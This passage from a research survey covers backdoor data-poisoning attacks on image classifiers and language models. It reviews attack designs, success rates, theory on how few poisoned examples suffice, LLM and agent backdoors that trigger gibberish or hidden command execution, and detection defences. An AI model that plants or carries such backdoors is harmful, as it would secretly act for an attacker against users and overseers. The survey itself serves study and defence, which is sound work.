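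This could reduce the number of poisoned pictures an attacker needs. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 poisoned pictures for 100 classes, or ten per class. Seven bits are enough to give every class its own code, since 2⁷ = 128. If about half the codes have a 1 in any given place, the network trains on roughly 500 examples of each value of each bit. Adding more classes would barely change that number.

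Yin and colleagues re-ran the attack on 100 classes from ImageNet, where it succeeded 99.8% of the time and barely reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded only 94.5% of the time on one of the two networks they tested and 100% on the other. They think the method works less well with small images and few classes because it needs large patches and long codes. These runs used no data augmentation, so they do not show how well the codes work after flips and crops.

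### Pushing a picture towards its false label: PPT

The attack that Huang and colleagues propose, PPT, starts from an ordinary classifier that the attacker trains on the clean dataset. For each picture to be poisoned, the attacker draws a false label c and changes the picture in small steps that lower the classifier's loss for c:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − a · sign(∇ℓ(f(xₜ), c))

Here ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and a is the step size. The attacker limits the total change to ε, as in Marksman, and adds the picture to the training set with label c. Once the victim deploys the classifier, the attacker alters new pictures the same way.

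Huang and colleagues call such a trigger "positive" because it pushes a picture towards the target label even in a clean network. A white square is "neutral" because it has no such effect until the network learns it.

With 1% of the data poisoned, PPT succeeded 98.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on German traffic signs, but only 22.2% on Tiny ImageNet. With 10% poisoned, its rate on Tiny ImageNet rose to 63.5%. One-patch-per-class reached 5.0% there, and a baseline that warps the picture slightly differently for each class reached 50.4%. The conference version by Huang and Wong (2025) repeats the main results.

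The attack also has a clean-label version, in which the attacker pushes each picture further towards its true class without changing its label. With 10% of the data poisoned, this version succeeded 92.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.8% for patches. On traffic signs it succeeded only 39.8% of the time.

Some of PPT's success does not come from poisoning. The triggers are adversarial examples, and in a separate test on CIFAR-10 with a slightly tighter limit on the changes, they fooled classifiers trained on clean data 41% to 76% of the time. Poisoning 1% of the data raised this to between 82% and 97%. An attacker who can make these triggers would therefore have a fair chance of success without contributing any data, whereas a corner square almost never fools a classifier trained on clean data.

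### A region for every class: SFIBA

Yin and colleagues return to using the trigger's position to select the target class. They divide the picture into separate blocks and assign each class one block and one colour channel. On CIFAR-10, four blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and three colour channels allow 12 classes. Pictures of 64 × 64 pixels allow 48 classes, and pictures of 256 × 256 pixels allow 300 with slightly larger blocks.

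To keep the mark faint, Yin and colleagues split the block into its spatial frequencies, mix in part of a trigger image's frequencies and convert the result back to pixels. They then keep only the horizontal or only the vertical part of the change, alternating between neighbouring blocks, and adjust its strength for each picture. Without the conversion to frequencies, an equally faint trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time on CIFAR-10. When they left out both the directional step and the strength adjustment instead, the attack still succeeded at least 97% of the time for every target label.

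With 3% of the data poisoned, the full attack succeeded 99.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on German traffic signs. With 2.5% poisoned, it succeeded 99.2% of the time on 100 classes of ImageNet. In their tests, One-to-N succeeded 60.8%, 14.0% and 11.6% of the time on the same three datasets, so brightness is a much weaker way to select among many labels.

These success rates come from training with data augmentation that moves the trigger around. In the ten-region example in the previous section, mirroring was harmful because it moved most marks into another label's region. SFIBA's layout on CIFAR-10 avoids this. Its blocks cover pixel columns 0–7 and 16–23, and mirroring moves them to columns 24–31 and 8–15, which are empty:

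```
pixel columns       0–7    8–15   16–23   24–31
original picture     A      –       B       –
mirrored picture     –      B       –       A
```

Crops do little harm either, because neighbouring blocks start 16 pixels apart and a four-pixel shift still leaves each mark closest to its own label's block.

### Why distant triggers should not interfere

Yin and colleagues also offer a proof that triggers in separate regions interfere little. It builds on the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which shows that training a very wide network resembles kernel regression. In kernel regression, the prediction for a picture z is a weighted average of the training labels, and the weight depends on how similar each training picture is to z. For similarity they use

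K(z, x) = exp(−2γ‖z − x‖²)

This is 1 for identical pictures and shrinks towards 0 as their pixels differ more, at a rate set by γ. With clean pictures xᵢ and poisoned pictures x′ⱼ, which all carry the target label c, the score for c is

φ(z) = [Σ K(z, xᵢ) over clean pictures of class c + Σ K(z, x′ⱼ)] / [Σ K(z, xᵢ) over all clean pictures + Σ K(z, x′ⱼ)]

The proof treats c as the prediction if this score is above 0.5.

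Suppose the training pictures have the trigger in region A, and the attacker later puts it in region B. A poisoned training picture and its original are identical in region B, so a mark there changes the similarity to both by the same factor. If x is the unmarked test picture and z is x with the mark in region B, then

K(z, x′ᵢ) / K(z, xᵢ) = K(x, x′ᵢ) / K(x, xᵢ)

The mark in region B therefore gives the poisoned versions no advantage over their originals. The mark is also faint, so the other similarities hardly change, and the score for c stays below 0.5, as it did for the unmarked picture. Yin and colleagues conclude that the network can link region B to a different label.

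The argument relies on several strong assumptions. It treats half of the training set as poisoned, although the experiments use 3% or less, and it covers one target label at a time. It also requires the faint trigger to change the similarities a lot in region A but hardly at all in region B.

The choice of K is a bigger problem. This formula compares pictures pixel by pixel, so it cannot recognise the same pattern in a different position. A convolutional filter can, which is the main reason to expect interference. The experiments are better evidence than the proof. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time for each of the ten target labels. Separate regions may not be necessary. When Yin and colleagues put two differently oriented triggers in the same block and colour channel, the triggers still had success rates of 90.8% and 89.2%.

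### The attacks side by side

The table shows the assumptions and results of each attack. The figures in brackets are changes in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without poison.

| Attack | Attacker's assumed access | Dataset | Target labels | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marksman | control of training | CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 10% | 94.3% (−0.5) | 100% |
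| Marksman | control of training | Tiny ImageNet | 200 of 200 | 10% | 57.5% (−0.4) | 99.9% |
| M-to-N, one trigger per label | whole training set | CIFAR-10 | 5 of 10 | about 2% | 93.3% (−0.7) | 99.7% |
| M-to-N, one trigger per label | whole training set | traffic signs | 5 of 43 | about 2% | 99.2% (−0.2) | 99.6% |
| Universal backdoor, re-run | knowledge of the network | ImageNet, 100 classes | 100 of 100 | not stated | 87.6% (−0.1) | 99.8% |
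| PPT | whole training set, network type | CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 1% | 94.2% (−0.1) | 98.5% |
| PPT | whole training set, network type | traffic signs | 43 of 43 | 1% | 99.3% (+0.2) | 85.5% |
| PPT | whole training set, network type | Tiny ImageNet | 200 of 200 | 10% | 57.8% (−1.2) | 63.5% |
| SFIBA | training set, not the network | CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 3% | 93.7% (−0.9) | 99.7% |
| SFIBA | training set, not the network | traffic signs | 43 of 43 | 3% | 97.6% (−0.4) | 99.8% |
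| SFIBA | training set, not the network | ImageNet, 100 classes | 100 of 100 | 2.5% | 86.7% (−1.5) | 99.2% |

Poisoned data alone can therefore reach every class, at least when there are no more than 100. The rows are only roughly comparable because the groups used different training settings and picture sizes. Yin and colleagues enlarged the traffic signs to 64 × 64 pixels, while Huang and colleagues used 32 × 32.

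### Ten triggers in one training set

In the attacks described so far, a single attacker designed all the triggers so that they would not clash. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, studied what happens when up to ten attackers poison the same data without coordinating. They took ten known triggers, including a single pixel, a checkerboard, a blended image, faint stripes and a slight warp, and applied each to a different tenth of the poisoned pictures.

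They labelled the poisoned pictures in three ways: all with one shared target, each with the class after its true one, or with targets chosen at random. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten triggers and four types of network on CIFAR-10.

| Total poisoning rate | Pictures per trigger | One shared target | Next class | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
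| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 96% throughout. The ten backdoors coexist when there are many poisoned pictures, but with few, their success rates vary widely, which the averages don't show. With ten poisoned pictures per backdoor and a shared target, a trigger that varies from picture to picture succeeded 90.3% of the time, while the single-pixel trigger succeeded 10.6% of the time. Li, He and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to weak triggers, not to interference between triggers.

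Two of the triggers probably interfered with each other. With random targets and 10% of the data poisoned, the checkerboard succeeded only 51.6% of the time and an adversarially altered version of it 41.8%, while the other eight triggers all reached at least 88%. With a shared target, the two checkerboards were also close to 100%. If the two had different targets and the network could not distinguish them, its choice of target would not depend on which checkerboard was present, and their success rates would add up to about 100%; the actual total is 93%.

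Later training can also overwrite a backdoor. When Li, He and colleagues trained the same network on one new trigger after another, the success rate of the single-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after the second trigger and to 2.5% after the third. This applies more to a network that people pass on and retrain than to contributors whose data goes into the same training run.

### Choosing which class becomes which

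The "next class" column in the table shows how expensive it is to make the target depend on the true class. Wang, Tian and colleagues reduced this cost in November 2025 by sending groups of similar classes to distant targets, as described in the previous section. They form the groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and then choose the assignment G that maximizes the total distance

Σ over groups C · Σ over classes j in C · d(j, G(C))

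This is a matching problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly. The method raised the success rate by an average of 6.7% on CIFAR-10, 16.4% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 14.1% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with earlier ways of choosing targets.

The true class of the picture still fixes the result, however, so the attacker gains no free choice of target.

### What is left for a strict contributor

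In the strict threat model, the attacker sees only their own examples, does not know the network and cannot pick the most useful pictures from the pool. Marksman in its original form does not meet these conditions. Its frozen generator might meet them if the attacker trained it on their own data, but the conflicting results make it hard to say how well it would work.

According to Yin and colleagues, the universal backdoor requires precise knowledge of the victim's network, which also rules it out as they describe it.

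M-to-N and PPT both use the whole training set to prepare their triggers. A contributor would have to use their own pictures or a similar public dataset instead. This seems feasible for M-to-N, since two random selections of trigger pictures gave nearly the same success rate (99.87% and 99.95%). But the contributor would need pictures of each target class, and the network that hides the triggers would have less training data.

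PPT does not depend much on the attacker guessing the victim's network architecture. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded at least 87% of the time across 16 combinations of attacker's and victim's networks. Those tests did not vary the training data, but Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack became weaker when they changed both the network and the data, and PPT might too.

SFIBA comes closest to meeting the strict conditions. Its triggers do not depend on the network or on anyone else's pictures, and Yin and colleagues chose the pictures to poison at random. The main obstacle is the amount of poison, since 3% of CIFAR-10 is 1,500 false labels. Someone who supplied 2,000 of the 50,000 pictures would have to mislabel three quarters of them, although only about 3% of the labels in each class would be wrong. Yin and colleagues also drew their pictures from the whole training set, so a contributor with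 pictures of only a few classes might do worse.

One patch per class is just as easy for a contributor to prepare and may need less poison when there are few classes. In Huang and colleagues' test, 500 poisoned pictures were enough for ten classes. The patches are easy to see, but that can be an advantage when the attacker uses the backdoor, because fainter triggers work only if the attacker can alter the image file before the classifier receives it. Doan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Marksman. The intruder who wants to pass as Bob or Alice in front of a camera would need a trigger they can wear.

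## Why clean accuracy survives and how few examples suffice: 2021 to 2026

Backdoor attacks often put hundreds of false labels into a training set, yet most lower clean accuracy by about a percentage point or less. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, gave a mathematical explanation. Ordinary pictures never carry the trigger, so a classifier with spare capacity can assign the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger and still classify every other picture as before.

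### Spare capacity

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Suppose each picture is a list of d numbers, but clean pictures vary in only s of the d directions. The classifier has a weight for every direction, but the weights for the other d − s directions don't affect how it classifies clean pictures. If the trigger points in one of these unused directions, training can fit the false labels by adjusting that direction's weight. In MNIST, the corner pixels are always dark, so they are unused directions.

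Manoj and Blum prove that if d is large enough compared with s, a randomly chosen direction will probably work, so the attacker does not have to know which directions are unused. This suits a contributor who cannot see anyone else's data.

To cover other classifiers, they define memorization capacity. This is the largest number of groups of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that the learner could label in any combination while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary data. Counting only the groups that a permitted trigger can produce, a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity is at least one, and no attack can succeed if it is zero.

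For example, suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the classifier can switch between two labels at most d times along the line. If the correct rule needs s switches, d − s are left over. Giving a single point the wrong label takes two switches, one just before it and one just after, so the classifier has room for at least (d − s)/2 exceptions, rounded down. With d = 7 and s = 1, it has room for three backdoors. In contrast, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has no spare capacity if the data fill a solid region around that boundary, because any tilt changes the label of some ordinary inputs.

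Manoj and Blum also work out how many poisoned examples are enough. Let ε be the share of triggered inputs that may escape, δ the chance that the attack fails altogether, and V the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. Apart from a constant factor, the attacker needs

m = (V + log(1/δ)) / ε

This formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero as the training set grows, as long as the number of poisoned examples stays above m.

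As a forecast, the formula greatly overestimates how many examples an attack needs. A linear classifier on MNIST's 784 pixels has a V of about 784, so with ε and δ both at 5% the formula gives (784 + 3) / 0.05, or about 16,000 examples. Real attacks on much more flexible networks have needed fewer than 100. The proof also covers only two classes and assumes that training fits every example perfectly.

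### A trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is another feature in the data, like a cat's ears. They pasted computer-generated hats on ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained network more likely to answer "cat". Sometimes the attacker need not change the training data, because an ordinary ImageNet classifier tends to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to a picture. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the clean data or the attack.

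They measure a feature's strength by how much one more example of it changes the network. Let g(k) be the network's average score for the attacker's label on triggered pictures when k training pictures carry the trigger. The strength is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

To estimate this, they put a small red square on 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures (1%) and gave them all the same false label. They trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and grouped the networks by the number of poisoned pictures in their half. The score on triggered pictures rose with that number, while the scores on clean pictures did not change. This is direct evidence that real networks can learn the trigger separately from everything else. However, the test covered a narrow range of poisoned pictures, because a random half of the data contains about 250 of the 500 and rarely fewer than 215 or more than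 285.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger of a successful attack is usually the strongest feature in the training set. If g is low without poison and high with it, it must rise steeply somewhere in between, but not necessarily everywhere. When they poisoned 5% of the pictures and trained on random halves of the data, each half contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, and adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore essentially zero, even though the backdoor worked. It became clearly positive again when they trained on random samples of 30%, with about 750 poisoned pictures each. A network can evidently learn a trigger fully from a limited number of examples, after which more poison adds very little.

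A backdoor can also have a strong effect on the output without leaving a prominent trace inside the network. *BAN* (2024) reports that a BadNets patch succeeded 99.7% of the time, but its internal features were harder to separate from ordinary ones than those of three newer attacks.

### The trade-off between strength and share

An attacker who can poison very few examples might compensate with a more conspicuous trigger. In September 2026, Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated how conspicuous it has to be. They use a model simple enough to solve exactly, with two equally common classes whose examples scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud:

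- clean source examples: x = μ + noise, label +1;
- clean target examples: x = −μ + noise, label −1;
- poisoned examples: x = μ + a·v + noise, label −1.

Here v is the direction of the trigger, a is its strength, and p is the share of the source class that the attacker poisons. The source class is half of the data, so the poisoning rate is p/2.

S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between the two centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise along the line joining them. The best clean classifier is right with probability Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so S = 1.5 means 93.3% accuracy. T is the trigger's strength in the same kind of unit. The results below are for a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes.

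The classifier is a single neuron:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

A positive output means the source class, and a negative output means the target class. Training chooses the weights by least squares. With fixed features, β is zero and the classifier is linear. With learned features, training can also use the squared term, and u points in the direction of the trigger.

Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. The false labels move the boundary slightly into the source class, so that class loses some accuracy and the target class gains almost exactly as much. For S = 1.5 and p = 1%, the formulas predict that the source class loses about 0.28 percentage points and the target class gains about the same. The average therefore changes only by order p². A developer who checked each class separately could in principle see the shift, but ordinary variation between training runs would probably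 hide it.

### Why a learned detector is cheaper

With fixed features, the poisoned examples affect training only by shifting an average. Least squares gives the trigger direction a weight roughly proportional to p·a, because a share p of the source examples is displaced by a. A triggered test input is displaced by a as well, so its output moves by an amount proportional to

(p·a) · a = p·a²

To keep the attack equally effective with less poison, the attacker must keep p·a² constant. The strength therefore has to grow as p^(−1/2).

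With learned features, the neuron squares the input's component along the trigger. This squared feature is about a² for a poisoned example, so least squares gives it a weight proportional to p·a². For a triggered test input the feature is again about a², and the output moves by an amount proportional to

(p·a²) · a² = p·a⁴

Against learned features, the trigger's strength has to grow only as p^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, compared with 10 times as strong against fixed features.

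Seddik and Seddik also give formulas for the strength itself when p is very small. Let z be the point below which the desired share of a normal distribution lies, 1.28 for a success rate of 90%, and let

κ = S(S + z) / (1 + 2S²)

The required strengths are

fixed features: a = (1/T) · [2κ / ((1 − κ)p)]^(1/2)

learned features: a = (1/T) · [4κ / ((1 − κ)p)]^(1/4)

For S = 1.5 and T = 1, κ is 1.5 × 2.78 / 5.5 = 0.759. With p = 0.01, fixed features require √(6.29 / 0.01) = 25.1, and learned features require (12.57 / 0.01)^(1/4) = 5.95.

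| Poisoned share of source class | Strength, fixed features | Strength, learned features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.1 | 5.95 | 4.2 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

At the larger share, p = 1%, the formula for learned features somewhat underestimates the trigger strength needed. In the exact solution, a strength of 5.95 gives a success rate of only about 80%, and reaching 90% takes about 7.7. At p = 0.01%, the formula is close to the exact solution. Learning features still does not make a perfect attack possible. For S = 1.5 and very small p, the success rate levels off at 98.5% in both cases, however strong the trigger is.

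The result depends on u pointing towards the trigger. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the trigger, so a frozen random feature would barely detect it. When Seddik and Seddik also trained the direction, its alignment with the trigger was between 0.64 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. This supports their assumption, but they tested it only at p = 10%. Gu and colleagues found trigger-only filters in their digit network, which suggests that larger networks learn such detectors too.

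### Tests on three image datasets

Seddik and Seddik tested their predictions on pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the average and the spread of each pair, drew 10,000 artificial examples from Gaussian distributions with the same values, poisoned those examples, and trained the neuron on them instead of on the pictures. For p between 1% and 36%, the required strength followed the predicted powers of about −1/4 and −1/2.

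The table gives their results for p = 1%, with learned features first and fixed features second.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success, a = 1 | Success, a = 3 | Success, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% / 85% | 97% / 15% | 99% / 28% | 100% / 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% / 94% | 95% / 7% | 99% / 10% | 99% / 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71–72% / 66% | 53% / 33% | 97% / 28% | 99% / 42% |

The success rates of 33% and 28% on CIFAR-10 show no backdoor, since that classifier gets about a third of clean examples wrong. In theory, clean accuracy should be the same with fixed and learned features, but on MNIST it differs by 12 points. The two classifiers must therefore have differed in some way that the theory leaves out, which could account for part of the gap in success rates.

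A separate experiment compared a neural network trained with frozen features to the same network trained normally. A weaker trigger was enough for the normally trained network at every poisoned share tested, on all three image datasets and on synthetic data. This is encouraging for the theory, which covers one neuron, one trigger and two classes. But none of the tests on synthetic data went below p = 1%, so the figures for 0.01% in the worked example are predictions.

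The trigger's direction matters as well as its strength. In the paper's formula, T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), Σ describes the spread of the data, so T is large when the trigger points in a direction where the data vary little. The paper's text states the opposite. An always-dark corner pixel is the extreme case, because any brightness there far exceeds the normal variation. This may be why linear models learned the white square from modest amounts of poison despite the unfavourable power of −1/2. Seddik and Seddik tested the direction in which the data vary most, which by their own formula is the hardest for the attacker.

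### When the trigger can be too strong

In these calculations, the trigger is as strong in use as it was in training. A real attacker may have less control over the trigger in use, for example if it is a sticker that has to stay small. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) kept the strength in use fixed and varied only the strength in training. They proved that, for linear models, the attack is most successful at some intermediate training strength and becomes less successful beyond it.

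The fixed-feature formulas of Seddik and Seddik imply the same thing. For small p and T = 1, the weight along the trigger is proportional to

p·a / (2 + p·a²)

This weight is largest at a = √(2/p), about 14 for p = 1%, and then falls. If the trigger at test time is as strong as the one in training, its growing size makes up for the smaller weight. If its strength stays fixed, the attack loses its effect.

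Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger. A poisoned picture with a faint trigger looks much like a clean source picture with the wrong label, and fitting it distorts the boundary between the classes. A conspicuous trigger sets the poisoned pictures apart, so the classifier can fit them with little effect on the rest. Flynn and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 network on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned and a 2 × 2 pixel mark in the corner as the trigger. Over 25 runs, as the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy rose, while the attack's success rate peaked and then fell. Triggers in directions where the pictures vary little were the most effective, as the formula for T also implies.

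### 250 documents in a growing pool

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Larger models normally train on more text, so the smallest got about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the largest 260 billion. They poisoned each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

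The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share about 22 times smaller. The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a standard score for unpredictability. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and successful attacks produced increases above 200.

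Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution by extra clean text. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well across this range, so model size does not fully explain why it survives dilution. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that switched off a model's refusals.

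The share of the pool that a contributor must poison therefore falls as the pool grows. If 250 documents are enough, they make up 0.025% of a pool of one million and 0.00025% of a pool of 100 million. Someone who supplies 1,000 documents would have to poison a quarter of them in either case. A rule that limits each contributor to 0.01% of the pool would allow 100 documents in the smaller pool, which was too few to implant the backdoor in these experiments, but 10,000 in the larger one.

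Seddik and Seddik's theory can explain why dilution hurts the attacker so little, but not why it seems not to hurt at all, so they go too far in presenting it as the counterpart of this finding. In their model, an attack with a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed share of the data, not a fixed number of examples. If the share falls 22-fold, the trigger has to be about 2.2 times as strong with learned features, or 4.7 times with fixed ones. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen their trigger for the larger models. Manoj and Blum's formula fits better because it does not contain the number of clean examples, but its proof requires a model that fits its training data perfectly, which language models do not.

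The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how they are spread across the batches used in training. A model needed more of them when each batch contained many. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

### What the number depends on

Three studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent use its software tools in a hidden way. As in the earlier work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of clean examples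 varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181, so the study tested dilution over a narrower range than the earlier work did.

The clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

A more complicated trigger also takes more examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that activate only when several strings all appear in the input. Triggers with more strings required more examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000.

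Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into a useful assistant, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then trained the models through several more stages on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The success rates below count a test as successful if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

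| Model size | Trigger found in ordinary file paths | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived, and it worked better in larger models. Clean performance again looked normal. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

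But 0.1% of this training set is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005%, the poison was 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents, and the largest model still ran the command in some tests. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows the effect of model size but does not test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grow.

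### Dividing the poison among many labels

An attacker who divides B poisoned examples evenly among K target labels has B/K examples per label. With 500 poisoned pictures, that is 50 per label for ten labels and five per label for 100.

Manoj and Blum extend their proof to k triggers, although still with only two classes. The classifier must have a memorization capacity of at least k, and for each trigger the attacker needs

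mᵢ = (V + log(k/δ)) / ε

again apart from a constant factor. Going from one trigger to ten with δ = 5% raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 5.3, which hardly matters next to a V in the hundreds. Each trigger therefore needs about as many examples as it would alone, and the total grows roughly in proportion to k.

If the total cannot grow, the attacker could try stronger triggers. The theory of Seddik and Seddik covers only one trigger, so applying it here is an extrapolation. If each of K triggers acted as if it were the only one, with a share p/K, the required strength would rise by a factor of K^(1/2) with fixed features and K^(1/4) with learned ones. In the worked example with p = 1%, ten labels would raise the limiting figure from 25.1 to 79 with fixed features and from 5.95 to 10.6 with learned ones. Ten triggers that partly resemble one another could require more strength than this, because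 the network must also distinguish them.

In tests of ten triggers on CIFAR-10, Li, He and colleagues also found that success rates fell as each trigger got fewer poisoned pictures. With the same number of pictures per trigger, success rates were lower for random targets than for one shared target. This gap comes from the model having to return different labels, which the B/K calculation doesn't account for.

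With one patch per class, Huang and colleagues found that 50 pictures per class were enough for CIFAR-10 but not for Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that the amount of poison needed rises faster than Manoj and Blum's logarithm. But Tiny ImageNet is also the harder dataset, and no experiment has varied the number of target labels while keeping the pictures, the network and the poison per label the same.

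Dividing by K also assumes that poisoned examples for one label do not help the network learn another. This is not true of universal backdoors, because their triggers share parts.

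## Inspecting the data and the model, and what many target labels change: 2018 to 2026

A developer who suspects poisoning can check the training data, the finished network, or each picture the network receives in use. By 2019, researchers had published a well-known method for each of these checks. All of these methods look for something that differs from whatever it is compared with. Using many target labels can change that comparison, so a method that works against one target label may fail against ten.

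### Poisoned pictures that stand apart in their class

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) examines the features that a late layer of the network computes for each picture. If a "bird" class contains poison, most of its pictures have the features of birds and a few have the features of the trigger. The trigger is enough to predict the label, so training tends to amplify its signal. This pushes the poisoned pictures away from the rest, and the defender can use that separation to detect them.

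1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. In each class, average the features R(x) of all the pictures. Call the average μ.
3. Find the direction v in which the features vary most around μ.
4. Score each picture by its distance from the average along that direction: s(x) = ((R(x) − μ) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring pictures from every class. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned pictures the defender expects in a class.
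6. Train a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They took 250 or 500 pictures from one class, marked each with a single coloured pixel or a small X or L, and added them under the wrong label to the 5,000 pictures of another class. In one test with 250 pictures, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time before cleaning. The method then removed all 250, and the success rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a network trained without poisoned pictures. In the worst case they report for this type of network, 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures remained, but the success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

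The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so they must remove pictures from every class, including many clean ones. If they expect up to 250 poisoned pictures, they remove 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The method did not work when applied to pixels instead of features, because ordinary pictures vary too much.

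The method also needs the poisoned pictures to have unusual features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack that uses neither false labels nor a visible trigger in the training data. The defender knew which class contained the poison. That class had 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender could flag 135. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned pictures.

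### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train a network on the suspect data and compare pictures within each class. (This is not the group that used glasses as a trigger in 2017.) They take the outputs of the last hidden layer, reduce them to a few numbers per picture, and use k-means clustering to split each class into two groups.

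K-means splits a class into two groups whether or not it contains poison, so the defender has to decide whether one of the groups is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found that clean classes usually split into groups of similar size, while in a poisoned class the smaller group is about as large as the poisoned share. The defender can also measure how clearly the two groups separate, or train another network without one group and use it to classify the pictures left out. If most of its predictions differ from their labels, the group is probably poison.

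One of their tests used the all-to-all attack on MNIST. The attack put a pattern in the bottom-right corner of some digits and labelled each of them as the next digit up, so every class contained poison. Across their experiments, the method put poisoned examples in a different group from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. It splits each class separately, so poison in the other nine classes does not interfere.

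The defender can then average the pictures in each group and look at the results. For the digit 0, one average showed a 0 and the other showed a 9 with the pattern in its corner. Subtler triggers make poisoned pictures harder to separate from clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the features of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures overlap too much to separate when the trigger is a single pixel.

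### Less poison in every class

Using ten target labels does not defeat these methods by itself, but it can make the poisoned share of each class smaller and so harder to detect. In the earlier single-label example, the 500 poisoned pictures made up 9.1% of the "bird" class. If the attacker takes the 500 pictures evenly from all classes and divides them evenly among ten labels, only 1% of each class is poisoned.

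Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The left side is the squared distance between the average features of the clean and poisoned pictures. On the right, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ is an upper limit on how widely each group spreads in any direction. Taking the square root gives the distance that guarantees detection:

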